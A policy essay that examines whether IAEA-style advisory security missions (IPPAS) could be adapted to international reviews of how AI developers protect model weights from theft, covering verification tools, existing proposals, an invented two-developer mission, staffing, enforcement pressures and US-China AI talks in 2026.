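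Copying a file leaves the original in place, so a developer may not notice the theft or respond to it. The amended Convention calls on states to recover missing nuclear material and warn others of a theft, but a developer can't warn anyone about a theft it hasn't noticed. Even if it does find out, recovering the stolen file achieves little, because the thief may have made more copies. A lack of known thefts should not reassure reviewers much either. Many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

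Nuclear secrets are a closer parallel to model weights than plutonium is. Soviet spies copied information from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, and left the originals in place. One of them, the physicist Klaus Fuchs, passed on details of the bomb's design in 1945 and did not confess until 1950. IPPAS teams already review how states protect sensitive information, so they have some experience with things that a thief can copy. But a thief who copies a nuclear site's security plan still has to get past the guards to reach the plutonium, whereas one who copies a model's weights already has the model.

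In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Belfield answers the objection that AI is intangible. He accepts that a trained model may be intangible, but points out that training one takes enormous amounts of equipment and energy, which governments can monitor. This is a good answer for a body that checks who is training what, but it doesn't help with theft, because a thief wants only the finished model. Hatz reports that Sastry and colleagues, who also favour controls on computing hardware, acknowledge that the release of trained weights has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine such controls.

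A more promising answer is to make a stolen copy useless. If a developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key inside particular chips, a thief with the file would also need the key or the chips. Reviewers can count and seal chips much like containers of plutonium. *AI Security Priorities* proposes using hardware to enforce the protection of weights, and suggests that this could also support international verification. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes keeping a model's weights in a few places, with security that another party can verify. It warns that protection against the most capable states could take many years. Until then, reviewers would have to focus on how a copy could get out and who would notice.

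### Applying the IAEA's verification tools

Krawec examines the nuclear comparison in more detail than most writers. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses for safeguards, looks for an AI equivalent of each, and considers how feasible it would be technically, institutionally and politically, and how soon. She takes no side on whether there should be an "IAEA for AI". The table shows the three tools she discusses in most detail. The last column is not part of her analysis.

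| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Krawec's rating of feasibility | What it could show about weight theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research and other public information | A public database covering model releases, research and shipments of hardware | High | Thefts that someone has already reported |
| Voluntary reports that go beyond a state's legal duties | Developers publish more about incidents, tests and audits | Medium | What the developer knows and is willing to disclose |
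| An itemised list of nuclear material at a facility | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low | Where weights could be stored, but not whether anyone has copied them |

Krawec rates the database so highly because independent researchers could build it without permission from governments or companies, but it would be the least useful of the three against a secret theft. Reviewers would learn more from the hardware list, though she concedes it would need a central body with the power to demand it. She also acknowledges that many of the IAEA's tools depend on measuring nuclear material, and that there are no formal standards for verifying AI development.

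Her most useful idea for security reviews is to compare information from different sources. The IAEA checks what a state declares against what inspectors collect and what is publicly available. Reviewers of an AI developer could compare its list of data centres with planning records and news of hardware purchases, and ask about any site missing from the list. This would go further than an IPPAS mission, whose team compares documents, interviews and its own observations, but only within a scope the host has agreed to. A host that invited advice might resent such checks, though a foreign government that wanted assurance would probably insist on them.

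### Few hosts, mostly in two countries

IPPAS serves many countries with small nuclear programmes. The mission to Zambia reviewed only the security of radioactive material, which the country uses in areas such as medicine, mining and farming, according to Nuclear Engineering International. The seven-person team that went to Zimbabwe had a leader from Côte d'Ivoire and experts from Canada, Egypt, Türkiye, the United States and Zambia. Countries like these can host missions and send experts on missions elsewhere, so many governments have a stake in the programme.

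Frontier AI has far fewer potential host countries than nuclear security does. Belfield wrote in 2024 that international governance could focus on five to ten of the biggest companies, and most of the leading developers are in the United States and China. If a review body had only two main hosts, each might agree to a mission only if the other did, and a dispute between them could stop the programme. Other countries could supply reviewers but would have few developers of their own to offer for review in return.

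A small number of hosts also makes it harder to share lessons anonymously. The IAEA can publish a good practice from "a research reactor" because dozens of countries have one. With fewer than ten companies, readers, including interested competitors and thieves, could often guess which one a finding came from, especially if it described unusual equipment.

Belfield is right that oversight is more manageable when frontier development is concentrated in a few companies. Reviewing ten developers every two years would take five missions a year, only slightly more than IPPAS has managed recently. The workload would be greater if teams had to visit several data centres for each company, or if the number of developers grew. Belfield also assumes that progress will keep depending on huge amounts of computing power, and he says that better algorithms or ways of spreading training across many sites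 would weaken his argument.

Countries without leading developers might also host missions. If a company stores model weights in a data centre abroad, the government there has some responsibility for protecting them and may want advice. That country would be more like a typical IPPAS host than the United States or China, and might be easier to persuade to host a mission.

### The missing standard

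An IPPAS recommendation has to rest on the amended Convention, on IAEA guidance such as INFCIRC/225, or on a similar international text. Governments have agreed on no equivalent for AI, so if a reviewer said that a company lets too many employees handle its model weights, the company could reply that this is only an opinion.

Deciding which models need the most protection would also be hard. Two kilograms of unirradiated plutonium are Category I material in every country, and the physics behind that limit doesn't change. For AI, Belfield points to the amount of computation used in training, and in 2024 he saw 10<sup>26</sup> operations emerging as a common threshold for extra scrutiny. That number is only a rough guide to danger, because a better training method can produce a more capable model with the same computation. Governments can also abandon a threshold. In January 2025, President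 Trump revoked the American executive order that used this one.

Belfield suggests that governments could agree on RAND's security levels at the international AI summits that began in 2023. This would give reviewers a common vocabulary. He also sees emerging agreement that more capable models need stronger protection. But the levels come from a single American research organisation, and its experts disagreed most about the top two, which matter most for protection against states. Governments would need to negotiate the details and might want to remove measures that only American companies could afford.

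International reviews of AI developers' security could begin before there is a complete standard. Belfield notes that the IAEA's first safeguards guidelines, around 1960, covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that the agency expanded them later. The IAEA's security advisory missions (IPPAS) also began long before the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. But the first IPPAS teams already had the original Convention and the IAEA's recommendations to work from, and a review body for AI would start with much less.

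### Years between visits

The IAEA recommends a follow-up mission within three to five years, but the gap can be longer. Finland's second and third missions were ten years apart. Such gaps are tolerable at a nuclear plant because the buildings and material are often much the same when the team returns.

OpenAI increased the computing power it used for training 10,000-fold between GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023, according to Belfield's figures. He was writing in September 2024, before the release of GPT-5 and Claude 4, and within two years their developers had released successors to both. A review team that returned to an AI company after four years might find different models in different data centres, with many new staff.

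A single IAEA mission usually takes nine to twelve months from request to final report, which is slow by the standards of AI. In that time, a company could release a new model and move its weights to new hardware, so some findings might be out of date before the company received them.

Some parts of security change more slowly. A company may keep the same rules for vetting staff and cancelling former employees' access through several generations of models. Its security team's influence over managers who want to release a product quickly may also stay the same. IPPAS teams already spend much of their time on matters like these, and findings about them at an AI company could remain useful for years.

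A company's protection can become inadequate even if the protection itself stays the same. A foreign government may not seriously try to steal a model that is only modestly useful to it, but it might try to steal the model's successor. INFCIRC/225 tells states to update their protection regularly as threats change and new types of nuclear material appear. AI developers would have to update theirs much more often than IPPAS missions usually take place.

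### What carries over

The principle that each state is responsible for nuclear security within its borders would suit AI well. Few governments would give foreigners authority over their most valuable companies, but they might agree to hear advice they were free to reject. Reviewers would also be advising a government, which can change the rules for every developer in the country. Applying the principle to AI would need a new political commitment, since no treaty makes governments responsible for protecting model weights. If a company kept weights abroad, the governments involved would also have to agree how to divide responsibility, as they do for international nuclear shipments.

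The graded approach also carries over to AI. A small model that anyone can download needs no protection against theft, while one that could help someone make a biological weapon may need a great deal. Reviewers could ask how a company decides which models need more protection, and whether it strengthens security before training a more dangerous model. These questions would be useful even before governments agreed on exact categories.

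Security culture may carry over best, because it depends on people rather than on what they are protecting. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) traces the related idea of safety culture to the nuclear industry. It describes how the IAEA assesses safety culture by visiting sites, reading documents and interviewing staff, and reports that researchers want audits of AI developers' safety culture to become common practice. The same methods would work for security. A reviewer could ask engineers whether they ever bypass access controls to meet a deadline, and what happened the last time someone reported a problem. Staff might give the answers they thought their managers wanted, just as they might at a nuclear plant.

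The IPPAS method of reviewing a process without seeing the secrets involved would also work at AI companies. Reviewers could ask who tests the defences, who chooses the tests and how long the company takes to fix the problems the tests find, without learning what those problems were. This would reduce the danger from a reviewer whose government wants the weights. Belfield recognises that data centre audits raise concerns about sensitive information similar to those at the IAEA, and recommends pilot projects to find methods that do not reveal it.

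Rival governments could most easily accept a review of a company's security processes, but such a review would be least informative about whether the company could withstand a top state attacker. A criminal might give up at a company that fixes known faults quickly and monitors its networks. An intelligence service might look for a single flaw in a chip or a supplier's software, and a reviewer who saw only the company's processes would have little chance of noticing that flaw.

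Peer learning is harder to transfer to AI, because the people who know most about protecting one company's model weights often work for its competitors. According to the IAEA, IPPAS had drawn on experts from 40 countries by its 25th anniversary. AI has no comparable pool of experts who could review a frontier developer without a commercial interest in what they saw.

Nuclear security experts could fill some of the gap. Lackner and Kara say the two fields had little contact until 2025, when their research centre in Vienna and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, held two online meetings. The participants discussed how AI might help someone attack a nuclear site, not how to protect model weights. But nuclear security experts have long experience of vetting staff, controlling access to buildings and spotting corrupt insiders. RAND's experts disagreed widely about physical access and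 the recruitment of insiders, so advice from nuclear specialists could be especially valuable there.

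## What could an international AI security review achieve without enforcement power?

An advisory body could not enter an AI company without permission, order changes or impose fines. Governments might still want it to help protect model weights, reassure them that other countries protect theirs, and detect or deter neglect. It could provide help much more easily than reassurance. It would do little about neglect unless someone else penalised the companies or governments it criticised.

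### Help, confidence and neglect

A government that invites reviewers because it wants better security can benefit from their advice without being forced to follow it, provided the reviewers know something it doesn't. The United States has large intelligence agencies and several leading developers, so it might learn less from a visit than a country with its first big AI data centre would.

Quite a few countries could be in that position. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a count of 39 countries with public cloud regions, where customers can rent computing power. Thirty of them offer AI chips, and some may store a foreign developer's weights. But President Trump said in November 2026 that he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). If he does this, fewer countries will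 have American weights to protect.

Giving other governments confidence is harder. A team that worked like an IPPAS mission could not confirm that a company's defences would stop a thief, but it could establish that a country had clear rules and a competent regulator that checked whether companies followed them. An ally might find this useful when deciding whether to share sensitive research with the country's developers. The host could reassure that ally without publishing the full report, by giving it to two or three governments it trusted and a short summary to everyone else.

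Neglect is the most difficult problem for an advisory body, because a careless government is unlikely to invite one. A review team might catch a careless company in a more conscientious country, but this depends partly on who chooses what the team examines. Suppose a company has 200 systems that could hold model weights, and five of them contain unrecorded copies. If the team picks 20 systems at random, it has about a 41% chance of including at least one of those five. If the company picks the 20, it will probably offer systems it has already checked, and the chance could be close to zero.

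Deterrence also requires that exposure harm the company. Suppose that poor security saves a company $20 million a year, that a team visits every four years, and that each visit has a 40% chance of exposing the problem. The company saves $80 million between visits, so exposure would have to cost it more than $200 million to make poor security unprofitable. These figures are invented, and they leave out the company's own losses from a theft. But if exposure leads only to a confidential report, the company may face nothing worse than an awkward meeting with the regulator.

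### What existing proposals ask for

Belfield wants an inspectorate but expects it to develop slowly. His International AI Agency would grow in five phases. National AI safety institutes, government bodies that test models, would first evaluate the new models of 2025. They would then set up secure ways to share data and work together, while governments agreed common standards at AI summits. After that, the agency would start to monitor compliance, at first by comparing what companies published with regulations and independent findings. It would pilot audits and inspections of data centres only in the last phase.

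Some of this monitoring would cover theft. Belfield suggests checking whether a company has reached the level of security its own policy promises for a model of a given capability. He would limit inspections to the largest data centres and perhaps a random selection of chips, which inspectors would check for tampering with their monitoring features. He is wary of asking for more because companies fear for their trade secrets. That fear led American drug companies in the 1990s to lobby against a system for verifying the ban on biological weapons.

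His agency would not impose penalties itself, but under a separate "Secure Chips Agreement", countries that make advanced AI chips and the equipment for producing them would refuse to export large quantities of chips to any country that the agency had not found compliant. IPPAS missions are not backed by any such sanction.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* surveys ways for one government to detect another's violations. It uses three example goals: locating AI chips, checking that known chips are not carrying out a large training run, and confirming that the results of a model evaluation are genuine. Inspectors could start on the first goal immediately by counting chips and installing cameras, but most of the more technical methods would need years of research. The survey assumes that leaders are strongly committed to an agreement and that well-resourced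 states will try to cheat.

Some of these methods would suit an advisory body too. The survey rates interviews and whistleblower programmes as likely to be effective for checking many kinds of claim. An engineer who can speak privately to a visiting expert may mention a copy of the weights that the company's documents omit. Another method limits how much data can move in and out of a group of chips, so that they can run models that answer users' questions but cannot usefully join a training run spread over many sites. This limit would also slow anyone trying to copy the weights, so a company would gain some security by accepting it.

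In *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*, Brundage also wants inspectors to visit the biggest data centres to check that chips aren't going missing and that nobody is taking weights out on thumb drives. They would audit AI systems against minimum safety and security standards. He thinks this might be possible even between rivals, because nearly everyone wants to prevent some dangers, such as AI that makes biological weapons easier to create. If each country knew that the others were taking basic precautions, it would feel less pressure to abandon caution to keep up.

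Brundage says the body needs two things, access and credibility. An advisory body could perhaps match that credibility with a highly international and technically strong staff, but its access would depend on the host. He also warns of a "last mile" problem that affects any inspectorate. Inspectors might easily keep track of the ten largest data centres and still not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. In AI, some dangerous changes could take only minutes. A security review would have the same weakness, since an administrator could loosen the rules on access to the model weights the day after the team left.

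Wasil assesses the idea of an "IAEA for AI" without proposing a design. His comparison with chemical weapons shows that a right of entry is different from the power to enforce rules. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can send inspectors to any member state, sometimes within 12 hours of giving notice. In 2021, after inspectors had done their job, it suspended Syria's privileges for breaking the ban on chemical weapons, but stricter measures failed in the UN Security Council, where Russia supported Syria.

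Even leaving punishment aside, an advisory body would be weaker than these inspectorates, because it could not enter a site or report a problem without permission. Belfield, Brundage and the verification survey all call for reviewers who check compliance, and none appears to use IPPAS as its model. The part closest to the IPPAS model is one of the three main tasks of Belfield's agency, promoting research and sharing the benefits of AI, which could include helping countries build skills and computing infrastructure.

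### A mission to a country with two developers

An invented example shows what a review closer to IPPAS might look like. The host country has two frontier developers, Alder and Birch. About 30 governments have agreed on written guidance for protecting model weights, with a few general principles followed by more detailed advice. They have set up a small office to organise missions.

The host's technology ministry sends this office a formal request. No law obliges either company to admit foreign experts, so the ministry has to persuade them. Alder agrees to open its headquarters and one data centre. Birch is worried about its competitors, so it allows only interviews at its headquarters.

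The office offers five modules: national oversight, security management at companies, data centres, the movement of weights between sites, and staff and suppliers. The host chooses the first three, saying it wants to keep the visit manageable. The team will therefore not examine staff vetting or the companies' suppliers, although a foreign intelligence service might well use staff or suppliers to gain access.

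Seven experts take part, after the host has turned down one candidate from a rival state and another who recently worked for a competitor of Alder. Of their ten working days, they spend two with the ministry and the regulator, two at Alder, one at Birch, and five writing and discussing the report. The table shows what they learn.

| Subject | What the team sees or hears | What the host withholds |
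|---|---|---|
| The threat | Who wrote the national threat assessment, and when they last revised it | Which attackers and methods it describes |
| Copies of the weights | How many copies each company has on record, and who is responsible for them | Network diagrams and most locations |
| Access | How many people can copy the weights, and who approves exceptions | Names, and the design of the access software |
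| Security tests | Who chooses the tests, and how long faults take to fix | What the faults were |
| Incidents | The procedure for reporting a suspected theft | Whether one has ever happened |

Birch has recorded six copies of its best model. In an interview, one of its engineers mentions that researchers often make temporary copies for experiments and that nobody records them. The agreed principles call for a complete inventory, but the host's regulations require one only "where practical". The team therefore recommends that the government require developers to record every copy and delete those they no longer need.

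The team also proposes that the AI regulator send some inspectors to work for a few months with the country's nuclear regulator, which has long experience of vetting people for sensitive jobs. The agreed principles do not cover this, so it counts as a suggestion.

A few times a year, Alder's security managers copy a large dummy file out of the protected system without warning its monitoring staff, and measure how long the staff take to notice. The team can recommend this good practice to other countries without disclosing Alder's results.

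The experts learned of a real weakness from an engineer rather than a document, without seeing any secrets. They do not know whether a flaw in Alder's chips would let an intruder bypass the access software, or whether someone has bribed an administrator. They also have only Alder's own count of the people who can copy its weights.

If the host issues only a press release, a foreign government will know little more than that the mission took place and that the ministry took security seriously enough to request it. If the host publishes a summary, the foreign government will also know that the rules on copies were too weak, and can ask a year later whether the host has changed them. It will still know more about the host's regulations than about Alder or Birch, and will not be able to conclude that either company has reached any particular security level.

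With only two developers in the country, a summary that doesn't name the company at fault would give that company little protection, because a spy guessing at random would have a 50% chance of identifying it.

### How many experts would it take?

Suppose the body reviewed twelve developers a year, with seven experts on each mission and three weeks of work for each expert:

12 × 7 × 3 = 252 expert-weeks

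If a full-time employee works about 44 weeks a year, this is the work of about six people. But the body would need far more people if, like the IAEA, it borrowed experts for one mission at a time, because it would have 84 places to fill each year. If hosts rejected one candidate in three, it would need 126 willing candidates a year, unless some served more than once. The first 100 IPPAS missions drew on only about twice that many people over 27 years.

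A permanent staff would make the missions easier to staff. One team of seven would spend 36 weeks a year on missions, leaving little time for preparation or follow-up, but two teams would spend only 18 weeks each. The fourteen employees could also sign strict secrecy agreements and give up working for AI companies. The main drawback, which Bayer also sees for IPPAS, is that the body would have a narrower range of experience. It would also have to offer salaries competitive with those at AI companies.

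The calculation covers only the visiting experts. Hosts and companies would also have to prepare documents and release staff for interviews, which may be the larger burden. But twelve developers a year is more than the five to ten companies Belfield has in mind, and the body could save time by reviewing all the developers in a country on one longer mission.

### Choosing a design

Governments would have to settle at least four questions before the first mission.

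| Question | Case for one answer | Case for the other |
|---|---|---|
| Should members be allies only, or include rivals? | Allies can show one another more | Rivals have the greatest need for reassurance |
| Should teams review the national regulator, or companies? | A regulator holds fewer technical secrets, and one visit covers rules for every developer | The companies hold the weights, and some countries may have no regulator to review |
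| Should the host publish a summary? | Outsiders can ask what the host has fixed | Officials and staff may speak more freely if nothing becomes public |
| Should follow-up visits be fixed in advance, or by invitation? | Other governments would notice a cancellation | A government may agree more readily to a single visit |

Belfield expects the agency he proposes to consist of American allies, without China, because of general hostility between China and the United States, China's objections to American controls on chip exports, and fear of Chinese espionage. But he notes that China took part productively in the early AI summits, which had a large track that included China and a smaller one for American allies.

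A review body could copy this arrangement. Allies would send teams into one another's companies, while a wider group that included China would review only national rules and regulators. Rivals would learn less from the wider reviews but have less reason to refuse them.

Belfield's proposed agency would monitor companies and data centres, whereas a rival proposal, the International AI Organisation, would certify whole jurisdictions, much as aviation and shipping bodies do. He sees the difference as one of degree. For security, reviewing a jurisdiction works only if a national regulator does the detailed checks. The American accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a team reviewing federal oversight of model weight protection might find few binding rules to examine.

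A host that promised in advance to publish a summary could still wait a few months while companies fixed the most serious faults. Security researchers often give makers of commercial software time to fix a flaw before disclosing it. The delay would do foreign governments little harm.

Follow-up visits could be triggered by events instead of scheduled by date. Belfield observes that most of the important changes come with a new generation of models, every one to two years. A host could agree in its first invitation that the team would return before a developer deployed a much more capable model. The agreement would still be voluntary, but if the model were deployed without a return visit, other governments would know that the host's plan had not been followed. If each visit required a separate invitation, they would learn nothing from a long gap.

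### Pressure from buyers, insurers and other governments

Even if the review body could not penalise anyone, others might respond to its findings. For example, a government could buy AI services only from developers that had accepted a review and dealt with the recommendations. RAND's researchers described a similar approval scheme for sales to American federal agencies. Such a rule would put little pressure on a company that sells mainly to private customers, and a government that badly needed the best available model might waive it.

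Insurers could offer lower premiums to developers that shared their reports. American nuclear insurance gives some reason for optimism, but AI developers, unlike nuclear operators, do not have to share the cost of one another's failures. Insurers also have few known thefts from which to estimate the risk. Much of the harm from a stolen model would fall on people who might struggle to prove where it came from. In Gomes's view, legal liability can create economic incentives that technical safeguards cannot. If developers had to pay for harm done with stolen weights, they would have more reason to buy insurance and satisfy the insurer. Making them pay would require legislation, but a country willing to pass it could also pass a security law.

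Access to foreign markets can create stronger pressure, as it did for Thailand's airlines after a critical aviation audit. Belfield's version of this pressure uses access to chips. New chips make old ones obsolete within a few years, so a country that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying, and sellers can keep setting conditions. However, buyers can evade controls on chip sales or stop needing the chips. Gomes reports that American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million of advanced Nvidia chips in about eight months.

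China may also be relying less on American chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, on a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the best Nvidia chip it is allowed to buy. He thought China was trying to build its own chips and was probably many years behind. Even if he is right, each year of progress would weaken a threat to withhold chips. Belfield also acknowledges the objection that a chip agreement could look like an unfair division between countries allowed to have a technology and countries denied it.

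A government could also restrict the sale of AI services from developers that refuse a review. But it might use security as an excuse to protect its own companies, and other countries would suspect this even when the concern was genuine.

Reputation is easier to use. Developers want customers and staff to trust them, and they began publishing reports on new models before any law required it. Krawec thinks governments could encourage them to disclose more by warning that legislation will follow if they don't. This only works if developers believe the warning. At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. American companies may therefore see little reason to accept an international review to avoid stricter regulation. Reputation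 can also reward the wrong thing, since a company may get most of the credit simply for inviting a team.

All these pressures could make companies less candid with the review team. If a contract, an insurance premium or a supply of chips depends on the report, a company has a strong reason to hide its faults. Buyers and insurers could reduce this problem by asking whether a company completed its corrections on time, rather than how many faults the team found.

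### Where governments stand

The United States and China, the two governments that matter most, have begun to talk about AI, though not, as far as is publicly known, about reviewing each other's security. China's Ministry of Commerce said on 24 September 2026 that the two countries had held their first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in the United States (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026)). Presidents Trump and Xi Jinping then met in Washington. The White House announced that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026)). The governments also agreed to set up a channel to warn each other about AI incidents.

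In a speech before the next summit, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in charge, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, a Russian state outlet. He also mentioned the incident channel. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he told an audience before his trip that the two sides would advance the dialogue in Shenzhen.

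Trump and Xi met there for about an hour on 19 November. According to the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI safety risks. The next day, Trump announced that the two countries would create "joint guardrails" for AI, but gave no details or timetable. Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA notes that no written statement after the talks included this agreement.

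It is unclear whether the exchange due by November took place. The leaders discussed AI, but neither government appears to have announced a separate dialogue session by 24 November. They may have considered the Shenzhen talks sufficient.

The talks are also vulnerable to disputes over trade and technology. The first session took place within the trade consultations, and the current trade truce lasts only until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A new American rule limiting China's access to advanced AI chips took effect on the day the leaders met (*As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand*, 2026). Under these conditions, neither government is likely to let the other's experts into its AI companies.

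American allies are in a better position to start. In 2024, ten countries and the European Union agreed to form a network of AI safety institutes. Britain and the United States had already agreed that their institutes would run joint tests and explore staff exchanges. These institutes mostly study how models behave, so they would need to recruit people who know about physical security, computer networks and insider threats. But unlike a new body, they already have some experience handling companies' confidential information.

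The incident channel may be the most useful starting point for the United States and China. A stolen model that could help terrorists build a biological weapon would threaten both countries, and the amended Convention already asks states to warn one another about stolen nuclear material. Neither government has said publicly whether the theft of model weights would count as an incident. Either might hesitate to report a theft, because it would have to admit a serious failure to a rival it might suspect of being responsible.
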